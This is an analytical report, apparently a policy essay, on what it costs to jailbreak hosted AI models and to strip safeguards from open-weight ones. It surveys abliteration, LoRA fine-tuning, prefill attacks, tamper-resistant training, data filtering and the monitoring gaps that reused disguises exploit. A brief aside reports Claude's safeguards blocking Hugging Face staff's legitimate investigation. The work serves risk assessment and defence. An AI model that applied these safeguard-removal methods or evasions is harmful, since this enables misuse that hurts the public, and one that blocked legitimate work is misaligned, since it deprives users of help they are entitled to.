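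The GPT-Red results don't show whether attackers must double their spending each time a developer doubles its own, which is what developers would most like to know. Each new OpenAI model differs from the last in general capability and in much of its other training, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the compute OpenAI used for GPT-Red.

In the self-play experiment, Wallace and colleagues saved copies of the attacker and defender at different stages of training and matched them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender. A developer that stops training its model after release, while attackers keep improving theirs, should therefore expect the model to become cheaper to attack. The capability-gap law of Panfilov and colleagues predicts the same.

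For now, the developer probably has the advantage in this kind of training, though not with open-weight models. OpenAI can run millions of attacks on its own models without the query charges and bans an outsider would face, and it keeps GPT-Red for internal use.

### Raising the attacker's costs without changing the model

Account bans, identity checks and account monitoring make each attempt, or each failed attempt, more expensive for the attacker, but they don't make the model itself harder to jailbreak.

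When OpenAI's systems flag an account, the company can ban it, watch it more closely, limit what it can do, or ask the user to apply for trusted access. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can label each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

Suppose one attempt in five triggers a warning and the tenth warning leads to a ban (these figures are invented). An account then lasts about 50 attempts. FAR.AI's random search needed at least 635 queries for each universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5, so an attacker would use up 13 accounts. If a new account costs $200, the accounts cost $2,600 in total, compared with $58 for the queries. With stolen keys at $20 each, the total is $260. If the provider blocked individual messages but never counted the warnings, the attacker could do the whole search from one account.

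Monitoring across conversations also helps with attacks that no single message reveals. The threats to Astra that OpenAI describes include people who split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable and spread them over several sessions or accounts. For accounts that seem risky, OpenAI gives its monitors more context and makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests. This shifts some of the inconvenience from other users to suspicious ones.

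Repeated checks can partly make up for an imperfect monitor. On a deliberately difficult set of test cases, GPT-5.6's monitoring caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones. If it had an independent 80.6% chance of catching each cyber conversation, only 0.7% of attackers would get through three in a row. But the chances aren't independent, because an attacker who finds a disguise that gets past the monitor can reuse it. Account-level monitoring therefore probably works better against people still searching for a jailbreak than against those who already have a good one.

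Identity checks make a banned account harder to replace. OpenAI requires them for its most sensitive cyber features, which makes a vetted user's account worth stealing. Individual members must turn on stronger account security to keep access to Daybreak Blue.

The evidence for all these measures is thin and comes mainly from OpenAI's own descriptions, which omit how many attempts an abusive account typically makes before a ban. The company calls account enforcement "a coarse tool", because defensive work can look like an attack and lead to action against an honest user. The measures also do little against prompt injection, since the final attack needs no account. Defenders against prompt injection have to rely much more on the robustness of the model and the software around it, so training like GPT-Red's is more valuable there than against jailbreaks.

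## Experiments on removing safeguards from open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor use, control access, make later repairs or withdraw the model, as the UK AI Security Institute notes. The only safeguard left is refusal training, which an attacker can try to remove.

An attacker whose attempt fails loses computing time but no account. Removing the refusals is also a fixed cost, because one person can do it once and publish the altered model online for everyone. If removal costs $200 and 10,000 people download the result, the cost is two cents per person, and only the first person needs any skill. Users have to include most jailbreaks in every request, but the altered model answers without one.

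### From $200 to a few dollars

The best-known early measurement comes from *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, October 2023). The researchers gave Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, which Meta had invested heavily in making safe, a small amount of further training. With one chip and less than $200, they reduced the refusal rate of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, to about 1% of harmful requests on two tests. The model kept its abilities on two general benchmarks.

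Nine months later, *Badllama 3* (2024) reported removing the safety training from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in five minutes for under $0.50, and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 45 minutes for under $2.50. The published upper limit on the cost for a 70-billion-parameter model had fallen by a factor of 80, although the two limits are for different models. The paper attributes the trend to better training methods, which cut the chip time needed from hundreds of hours in 2022 to minutes in 2024. The changes to the model fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes that other people can attach to their own copy.

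Any further fall from $2.50 would hardly change who can afford removal. It matters more whether newer and larger models cost more to strip.

### Newer and larger models

Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, tried to remove refusals from 24 open-weight models, ranging in size from 0.6 billion parameters to one trillion (Kimi K2). They work for a security company, Cracken AI, and wanted a model that would help with authorised attacks on clients' systems. They used abliteration, which edits a model's weights directly, without further training.

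The project took about 600 hours of chip time on Nvidia H200s, an average of 25 hours per model. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, that is $100 per model. This figure includes testing each model at several strengths of the edit, so removing the safeguards alone probably cost less for most models. Kimi K2 presumably took much more chip time than the average. The figure excludes the team's labour, including the time spent repeatedly revising their example requests.

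On the team's own test, Kimi K2's refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%. On requests from public benchmarks, they fell only from 88% to 51%, so a single figure for refusals removed can be misleading. The models kept almost all of their general knowledge. On a broad exam, one of the 24 models lost 2.8 percentage points, and the others' scores changed by no more than 0.6 points.

The edit reduced cybersecurity refusals by only 15.5 points on average, and Mistral-Large and GLM 4.7 resisted it completely. Model size did not predict resistance, but the type of safety training and the architecture were better predictors. Hadetskyi and colleagues applied one fixed procedure to every model, whereas an attacker targeting a particular model would adjust it. They also detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, so a useless answer without those phrases counted as compliance.

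*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) allowed some adjustment of the edits by giving every model the same 100-trial search. It compared older and newer releases in five pairs of models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. From the older release to the newer one, the share of refusals that survived the established type of edit changed by between −1 and +37 points. For a more recent type of edit, the change was between −26 and +34 points. Only one of these changes, an increase for OLMo under the established edit, was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs.

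So some new releases resist better, but removal is not generally becoming more expensive. Young also measured how much of the safeguards remained after a fixed budget, and some verdicts depended on how far the edit was allowed to alter the model. An attacker with more time might remove the rest. Many people will not need to try, because volunteers already publish versions of popular models with the safeguards removed. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 commentary by Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism, describes a test of two such downloads, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests related to terrorism.

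Running the largest models can cost far more than removing their safeguards. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, more than the 1.1 terabytes of memory on the eight-chip server that Hadetskyi and colleagues used. Two such servers would cost $64 an hour at $4 per chip-hour. The model is too large for a home computer, but someone could rent the servers and sell access to a version without safeguards, spreading the cost over many customers. For this reason, Hadley calls size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property".

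### What a stripped model can still do

OpenAI tested removal on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the company describes further training that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on a test of difficult science questions. (Hadley writes that he knows of no major open-weight release whose developer has published such a test. OpenAI's paper seems to be one.)

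The OpenAI team then considered a richer attacker, with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to use a web browser for biology tasks and to solve hacking challenges. The trained model still did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company rated below its threshold for high risk. In biology it was at best slightly ahead of other open-weight models, which the team had not trained in the same way.

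Removing a model's refusals costs a few dollars and makes its existing knowledge available. Adding dangerous ability can cost hundreds of thousands of times as much, and in this case it produced a modest improvement. Being able to remove refusals cheaply is therefore dangerous mainly when the original model is already capable.

Removing safeguards can also damage a model in ways that a multiple-choice exam doesn't detect. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared ordinary models from two families with versions stripped of their safeguards, using decisions unrelated to harmful requests. The ordinary models refused none of the 10,800 decisions, so there was no refusal to remove. Yet the stripped models were more optimistic in both families, and their expressed confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. Someone who relies on a stripped model for a long project may get worse judgement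 from it without noticing.

### How the gap changes with model size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured what removal gains an attacker as models get larger. The toolkit, from FAR.AI, defines a model's "effective dangerous capability" as a product:

share of dangerous requests it answers × accuracy on related test questions

The safety gap is how much this number changes when the safeguards are removed. The study mainly covered five Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Before the safeguards were removed, most of the models answered fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, so the product stayed below 0.05 at almost every size. Afterwards they answered up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest.

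If the smallest and largest models both answered 95% of requests after their safeguards were removed, they would score 0.52 and 0.81, respectively. The gap widens because removing refusals exposes more knowledge in the larger model. The formula probably understates the growth with model size, because guessing gets 25% on a test with four choices. Counting only accuracy above chance, the largest model does about twice as well as the smallest, instead of one and a half times as well.

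A developer that tests only the version with safeguards would miss this growth. The Qwen 2.5 family showed the same pattern, but two families are too few to establish a general rule, and neither had safeguards designed to resist removal.

Removing safeguards by further training on just 51 examples lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses in larger models. Editing the weights directly was cheaper and had no noticeable effect on answer quality. This suggests that removing safeguards by editing weights carries little of the jailbreak tax, the loss of answer quality seen when some hosted models are jailbroken.

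### Models that comply without removal

An attacker often doesn't need to change a model's weights. Someone who runs the model can write the opening words of its reply and let it continue, which researchers call prefilling. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 23 prefilling strategies on 50 models from six providers, using 179 harmful requests, mostly about weapons of mass destruction.

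Every model was vulnerable. On six large recent models, the best single strategy usually succeeded on 74% to more than 90% of requests. When a request counted as a success if at least one strategy worked, the success rate was almost 100% for nearly all models. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant, at 75%. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones.

GLM 4.7 resisted Hadetskyi and colleagues' edit but was among the models whose safeguards prefilling defeated almost completely. Developers therefore gain little from blocking one cheap attack while another still works.

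In these success rates, a request counted as a success if any of 115 prepared openings worked, and automated judges decided what was harmful. A novice would still have to pick out the good answer, but the computing cost of 115 short replies is small.

FAR.AI tested three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model that refused every harmful request when asked directly. According to *Security Stress Test*, the attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of an attacker's time, or $25 to $250 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. FAR.AI ran the attacks through DeepSeek's official service, the only place where the company could still block them.

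Other models have few refusals to remove, so attackers can use them for some dangerous tasks without spending anything on removing safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. Kimi K3 also helped develop exploits and carry out offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

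In a broader comparison in September 2026, Scale AI gave six models 1,849 human-written cyber misuse prompts covering 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model gave a harmful and usable answer to 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model did so for fewer than 16%, and the best two for fewer than 1%.

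This measures how models respond by default to a user who sends one prompt and gives up if it fails, not the cost of an attack. The 44% gives some indication of the risk from casual misuse, but a determined attacker could remove the open-weight model's safeguards and get answers to most of the remaining 56% too. For the closed models, a rate below 1% on single prompts doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak that an expert could find in a few hours. The company doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't check whether the open-weight one is typical.

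### Training that resists tampering

Developers can try to make safeguards more expensive to remove. In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's further training and adjusts the model so that it still refuses harmful requests afterward. A related approach links harmful and harmless abilities, so that training the model to do harm also makes it useless for other tasks.

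Researchers usually measure the strength of such a defence by the number of training steps (small updates to the weights) it withstands. A review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that defenders often claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. In tests by other teams, the best defences lasted only several hundred. One likely reason is that defenders test the attacks they had in mind, while outsiders keep changing the settings until an attack succeeds.

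Hossain and colleagues systematically tested nine ways of tampering with 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters, trying 40 settings for each combination of method and model. They scored replies from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were, and rejected any attack that lowered the model's score on an academic exam by more than a tenth. Every model, including five with extra defences, reached at least 0.74.

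The exam requirement matters because careless training can destroy the abilities an attacker wants to use. Without the requirement, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B would have been one whose exam score had dropped from 59% to 18%, leaving it of little use to anyone.

TAR, which uses the simulated attacks described above, was the most successful of the extra defences, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 18% on the exam, compared with 45% for the ordinary version, a loss few developers would accept for so little protection.

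Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried to bypass such defences instead of overcoming them with further training. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, they tested abliteration against two defences, TAR and the self-destructing SEAM. The table shows the share of harmful requests that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered before and after abliteration.

| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
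|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary refusal training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against an attacker who skipped the kind of training it was designed to counter. TAR helped much more, although the paper's breakdown by number of attempts puts the attack's success rate against TAR on HarmBench at 77% instead of 33%, for what should be the same search. The results count a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edited model answered it. Kuo and colleagues found that ten well-chosen versions achieved 85% of the full effect on average, so the search does not cost much. As a defense, they propose adding simulated edits to the training, which lowered success rates by 10% to 20%.

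Defences do better against the specific attack they target. With one that Young cites, refusals fell by at most 10% after abliteration, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful material in the training data. Once tuned, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help a business avoid accidentally weakening a model's refusals when retraining it for its own purposes. No defence in the study, including Booster, withstood full-strength attacks.

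### Filtering the training data

Refusal training hides knowledge that the model still has. A developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning it by removing the relevant documents from the training data. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which should take more data and computing than removing its refusals.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The filter worked in two stages to save money. A simple search for listed terms cleared more than 90% of the documents, and a small classifier checked only the rest. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the total.

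The filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, a run that would cost roughly $10,000. The filtered models did much worse on questions related to biological threats, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

The team then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biology text related to such threats. The filtered models still resisted substantially. For comparison, the team tested defences added after training, which failed more than ten times sooner. Further training on harmless encyclopedia articles also undid those defences but did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

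The result is less reassuring in dollars than in training steps. The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or $140 at $4 per chip-hour. At that rate, the several hundred steps that defeat most tamper-resistant training cost less than $10. *Badllama 3* removed the safeguards from a model of similar size for under $0.50, so filtering raised the price by a factor of at least 270. That is an impressive improvement, but the experiment shows only that $140 of computing was not enough, and not how much would be. The same amount of training on a model ten times larger would cost about $1,400, which many attackers could still afford.

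The attacker also needs suitable training text and enough skill to judge whether the training has worked, which may be a greater obstacle than the computing bill. But like the computing, this work only has to be done once, and one capable group could do it for everyone.

An attacker can also get round the filter without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when given the relevant passage, as a search tool might do. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, largely prevented this. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the facts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much. That is less true of a novice who has the papers but can't understand them.

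The amount of training data a developer removes seems to matter. OpenAI roughly halved the material from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. o4-mini, which has similar general ability, was trained on the full amount of this material. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained both models not to refuse, then compared them, and found that the halving had no substantial effect on biology scores. A model may still learn a fact that appears half as often in its training data, whereas the filters in *Deep Ignorance* aimed to remove the subject altogether.

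Filtering training data probably suits biology better than cybersecurity. A model can write good software with little training on virology, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as fixing one. A developer that filtered out everything useful to a hacker would probably get a poor coding model. Even for biology, the evidence comes from small models and multiple-choice or short-answer questions. Nobody has shown that filtering would keep dangerous knowledge out of a model near the frontier under an attack with the million-dollar budget that OpenAI assumed.

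## Attack costs and the decision to release weights

Attackers can cheaply remove the refusals from most open-weight models, so a developer deciding whether to publish weights should judge the release by what the model can do without its safeguards. Developers have often reported how many harmful requests the released version refuses, but this is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do with it.

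The developer also needs to know what attackers can already get elsewhere, and at what price. Much of the disagreement about open weights is about how a released model compares with those alternatives.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release

OpenAI applied this reasoning to gpt-oss-120b in 2025. In the misuse training described in the previous section, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues had a nearly finished version of the model learn from expert biology material and practise on 264 hacking challenges. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software, so few outsiders could have trained it better.

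One biology test shows why testing only the version that people download isn't enough. The test requires written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts score about 20%. The ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the misuse training it scored higher than the experts. The misuse-trained model still did worse than experts on tests of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which the ordinary model rarely refused.

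The team then compared the misuse-trained gpt-oss with o3. In biology they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the released version. Gpt-oss beat this o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In outside tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model.

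This comparison treats o3 as if it had no safeguards, which is fair only if jailbreaking o3 was cheap. Otherwise, attackers had less help than the comparison assumes, and publishing gpt-oss added more risk than the scores suggest. The assumption is probably reasonable for experts, since the UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It is less reasonable for novices, who matter most to OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk.

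In cybersecurity, the training made no clear difference. The original model never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. An attacker could make that many tries against a copy of the software on their own machine, but on a live system the failures would probably expose the attacker.

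OpenAI concluded that the release added little risk and published the weights. The team acknowledged that richer training data or better tools might have produced a more dangerous model. They also expected that even small open-weight models might reach OpenAI's high-risk threshold if progress continued. The result therefore applies to one model in August 2025, and developers would have to repeat the test for each stronger one.

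### The case for release

Supporters of open weights usually argue from marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) defines this as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models and older technology such as web search. If a criminal can find the same instructions with a search engine, a model that repeats them adds little risk, even if its safeguards are easy to remove.

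*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the additional risk from publishing weights.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against that additional risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

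Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies disagreed partly because they covered different steps. They found weak evidence of marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, though they expected this to change as models and defences improved.

The US government took a similar view in 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, considered restricting weights, monitoring the risks, or simply promoting openness. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, it advised the government to monitor the risks and not restrict weights for the time being. The agency conceded that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

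Open weights also have benefits that a comparison of attack prices leaves out. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) notes that users can keep their data private, adapt the model, and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. Customers of Claude Fable 5 had no such guarantee and lost access to it for almost three weeks in June. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

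Releasing weights helps defenders as well as attackers. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. Hugging Face's staff needed such a tool in July, when Claude's safeguards blocked their investigation.

FAR.AI could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58, so someone who wanted forbidden help from a model of that quality had little need for the published weights of an equivalent model.

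### The case for restraint

A developer can't take back a model's weights after releasing them. This is a problem for the NTIA's approach, which left open the option of restricting weights later if monitoring showed that they had become too dangerous. Such a restriction could apply to new models, but it wouldn't remove copies of weights already released.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues warn that a series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level even if no single one advanced much on the last. GPT-5.5 scores about eight points higher than GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. Four open-weight releases, each scoring two points above the best before it, would add up to the same gain. Each developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk because it would be comparing its model with the previous release.

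Releasing a model's weights also sets the lowest market price for whatever the model can do, and open models tend to be cheaper both to run and to strip of safeguards. At advertised prices, a long attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to the Institute, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the Claude models, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

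Ament, Edelman, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, measured what such a model can do for an attacker. Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could have used the exploits to steal files and saved passwords from a person who merely visited a malicious page.

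If each victim yields $10, as in the example based on Carlini and colleagues' work, a $1,000 exploit pays for itself after 100 victims. Firefox has about 200 million users. The attacker still has to get people to visit a page containing the exploit before they receive the Firefox update. Lambert (2026) also points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that finding the exploit is only one stage of a real attack.

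Open models can also lower the price of attacking closed ones. DeepSeek-R1 was the best of the four attackers that Hagendorff and colleagues tested, and a Kimi model matched Claude at designing attack software. By Panfilov and colleagues' formula, if the best free attacker's exam score rises from 62% to 70%, its success rate against a target that scores 80% rises from about 9% to 15%. The number of attempts per broken request falls from about 280 to 165. The developer of the stronger, closed model then has to pay for better defences because of someone else's release, a cost that doesn't appear in a comparison of the two models' capabilities.

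In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed on Claude models with safeguards. They conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, though they accept that defenders can use the model too. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer. But the finding about safeguards agrees with tests of other open models by people without that interest.

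The evidence of actual harm is less clear. Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest hacking model at the time, had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 seemed about as capable, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of disaster. Lambert largely stood by the claim after a wave of serious software vulnerabilities in October, but was less confident and had doubts about the word "fine". Britain's NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks starting in September, shortly after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. The agency partly blamed cheap open models, but the timing doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 caused the rise.

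### How far open models trail closed ones

Both cases depend on how soon an open-weight model catches up with the best closed one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes each open-weight model's score on a general index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI has made similar estimates of general ability, and of hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The UK AI Security Institute compared models on its own cyber tests.

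| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| General ability, Raschka | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December 2026 |
| General ability, Epoch AI | Average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks, UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
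| Hacking ability, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka gives two figures for each model because the lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. The lag at release is more useful for judging the value of safeguards, because it shows how long an ability was available only from closed models. For Claude Fable 5.1's general ability, that period was 64 days.

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5, a model only two months older, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, so it may do better on such tests than on other hacking tasks. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private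 ones. Developers of open models may tune them to the public tests, in which case the lags measured on those tests are too short.

The Institute found that open models lagged by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months in 2025. It warned that this narrowing might not last, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since made unusually large advances. Epoch AI's later figure of six to seven months suggests that open models did not catch up much further over the summer.

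### What a few months of protection are worth

If attackers can switch to an unprotected equivalent after six months, the safeguards on a hosted model delay most misuse by six months rather than prevent it. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that governments can no longer keep these abilities from malicious users.

The delay can still be valuable if defenders use it. In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to trusted partners, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By Anthropic's account, GLM-5.3 brought comparable abilities to everyone less than five months later. Attackers could no longer exploit the flaws that had been fixed by then because of the partners' findings. Preparing for a new biological threat takes longer, so the same delay is probably worth less there.

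A shorter lag before an open equivalent appears particularly reduces the return on fixed costs. Suppose safeguards cost $3 million to build and test and prevent $2 million of harm a month (both figures are invented), and a company that spends $1 billion a year on computing spends another 1% to run a classifier. After the classifier's running cost, the net benefit is about $1.17 million a month. If an open equivalent appears after three months, the total gain after fixed costs is $0.5 million. If it appears after six and a half months, the gain is $4.6 million, about nine times as much. If it appears in less than about two and a half months, the safeguards cost more than they save.

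These calculations assume that attackers switch to the open model as soon as they can, and that it is as good for their purposes. Some will lack the skill to run it, and others will never look for it, so the protection lasts somewhat longer than calculated.

The lag also limits what one developer achieves by holding back weights. If a frontier developer withholds its model, attackers probably get the same abilities from another developer's release three to seven months later, and that release is just as irreversible. Withholding a model that trails other open models achieves even less. When Amazon released Ergo in December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a higher general score, had been available for almost four weeks. The argument for withholding weights is much stronger if one developer's decision influences others, or if a government can require all of them to do the same.

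### Three kinds of model compared

The price of misusing a model depends on whether it is hosted and how well its safeguards work. The table brings together figures from earlier sections, with ordinary open-weight models for comparison.

| Model | Cost to the first attacker | Cost to later attackers | Can the developer raise the cost later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted and cheap to break (Grok 4.5) | $58 to about $200 per universal jailbreak | Near zero with a shared jailbreak, until a repair | Yes |
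| Hosted and expensive to break (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol) | None found in 1,500 ready-made attacks; hours of expert work for some cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | Near zero with a shared jailbreak, until a repair | Yes |
| Open, with dangerous biology filtered out | More than $140 of computing for a small model | Near zero, if someone shares a retrained copy | No |
| Open, with ordinary refusal training | A few dollars to about $100 | Near zero | No |

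Publishing the weights of a hosted model that is already cheap to break hardly changes the cost of misusing it. Jailbreaking the hosted version may even be cheaper than running an open one. The open model GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At one byte per parameter, it needs at least three Nvidia H200 chips, and probably four to leave working space. Four chips would cost $16 an hour at the hourly rate of $4 per chip assumed earlier, so a day's use would cost more than the average search for a Grok jailbreak. However, publishing takes away the developer's chance to make the model more secure. A later version of Grok ranked much higher for security within months, but if the weights of Grok 4.5 had been published, that version would have stayed as cheap to misuse as it was at release.

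The case for keeping weights private is much stronger when a model is expensive to break. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people would pay $200 for a model's forbidden help, but only ten would pay $14,000 or have the skills to break it themselves. If publishing the weights lowers the price from $14,000 to $200, the number of potential attackers rises from ten to 1,000. If a comparable open model would have appeared six months later anyway, the release is responsible for the extra 990 people for those six months. If the private model could already be jailbroken for $200, all 1,000 could afford to attack it before the release. Publishing weights therefore does more harm when a developer's safeguards are better, and a developer with poor safeguards can't use their failure as a general argument for openness.

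An open model with biology data filtered out of its training set doesn't lower the cost of getting biological help, so hosted models' safeguards keep their value until someone publishes an unfiltered model of similar ability. That could take much longer than the general lag if most open-weight developers filter, but a single developer who doesn't could release such a model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues found that halving the biology data in gpt-oss made little difference, and they take some reassurance from this because an attacker who added the missing data back might not gain much quickly either.

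### What developers and governments now require

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the clearest recent case of a developer delaying the release of weights because of what a model can do. Axios reports that the company held the weights back for two weeks and first gave access to selected security partners. Z.ai then published them under the MIT licence, which lets people use and alter the model with almost no conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and have set no end date for this requirement.

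Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also added request screening, monitoring and refusal training. But anyone who downloads the model can leave out the screening and monitoring and remove the refusal training. Epoch AI found that the model trailed closed ones by six to seven months, and the two weeks gave defenders less than a tenth of that time. However, Z.ai's partners had access to the model itself, which may help them prepare against it more than access to a different, closed model would.

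An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for the US government to test advanced models before release. On 4 August officials told AI companies that the government would not safety-test open-weight models, according to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* ("White House AI review excludes US open-weight models", 2026) says the scheme covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reach the frontier.

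That condition could leave out the releases that matter most for attack prices. Open models that always trail by four months never reach the frontier, yet each release makes abilities that were at the frontier four months earlier available without safeguards. A fixed threshold, such as whether a model with its safeguards removed can build a working exploit without help, would avoid this. The scheme would also miss the strongest open models as long as they come from Chinese companies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does test those models, but its assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared in mid-September, after the weights were public.

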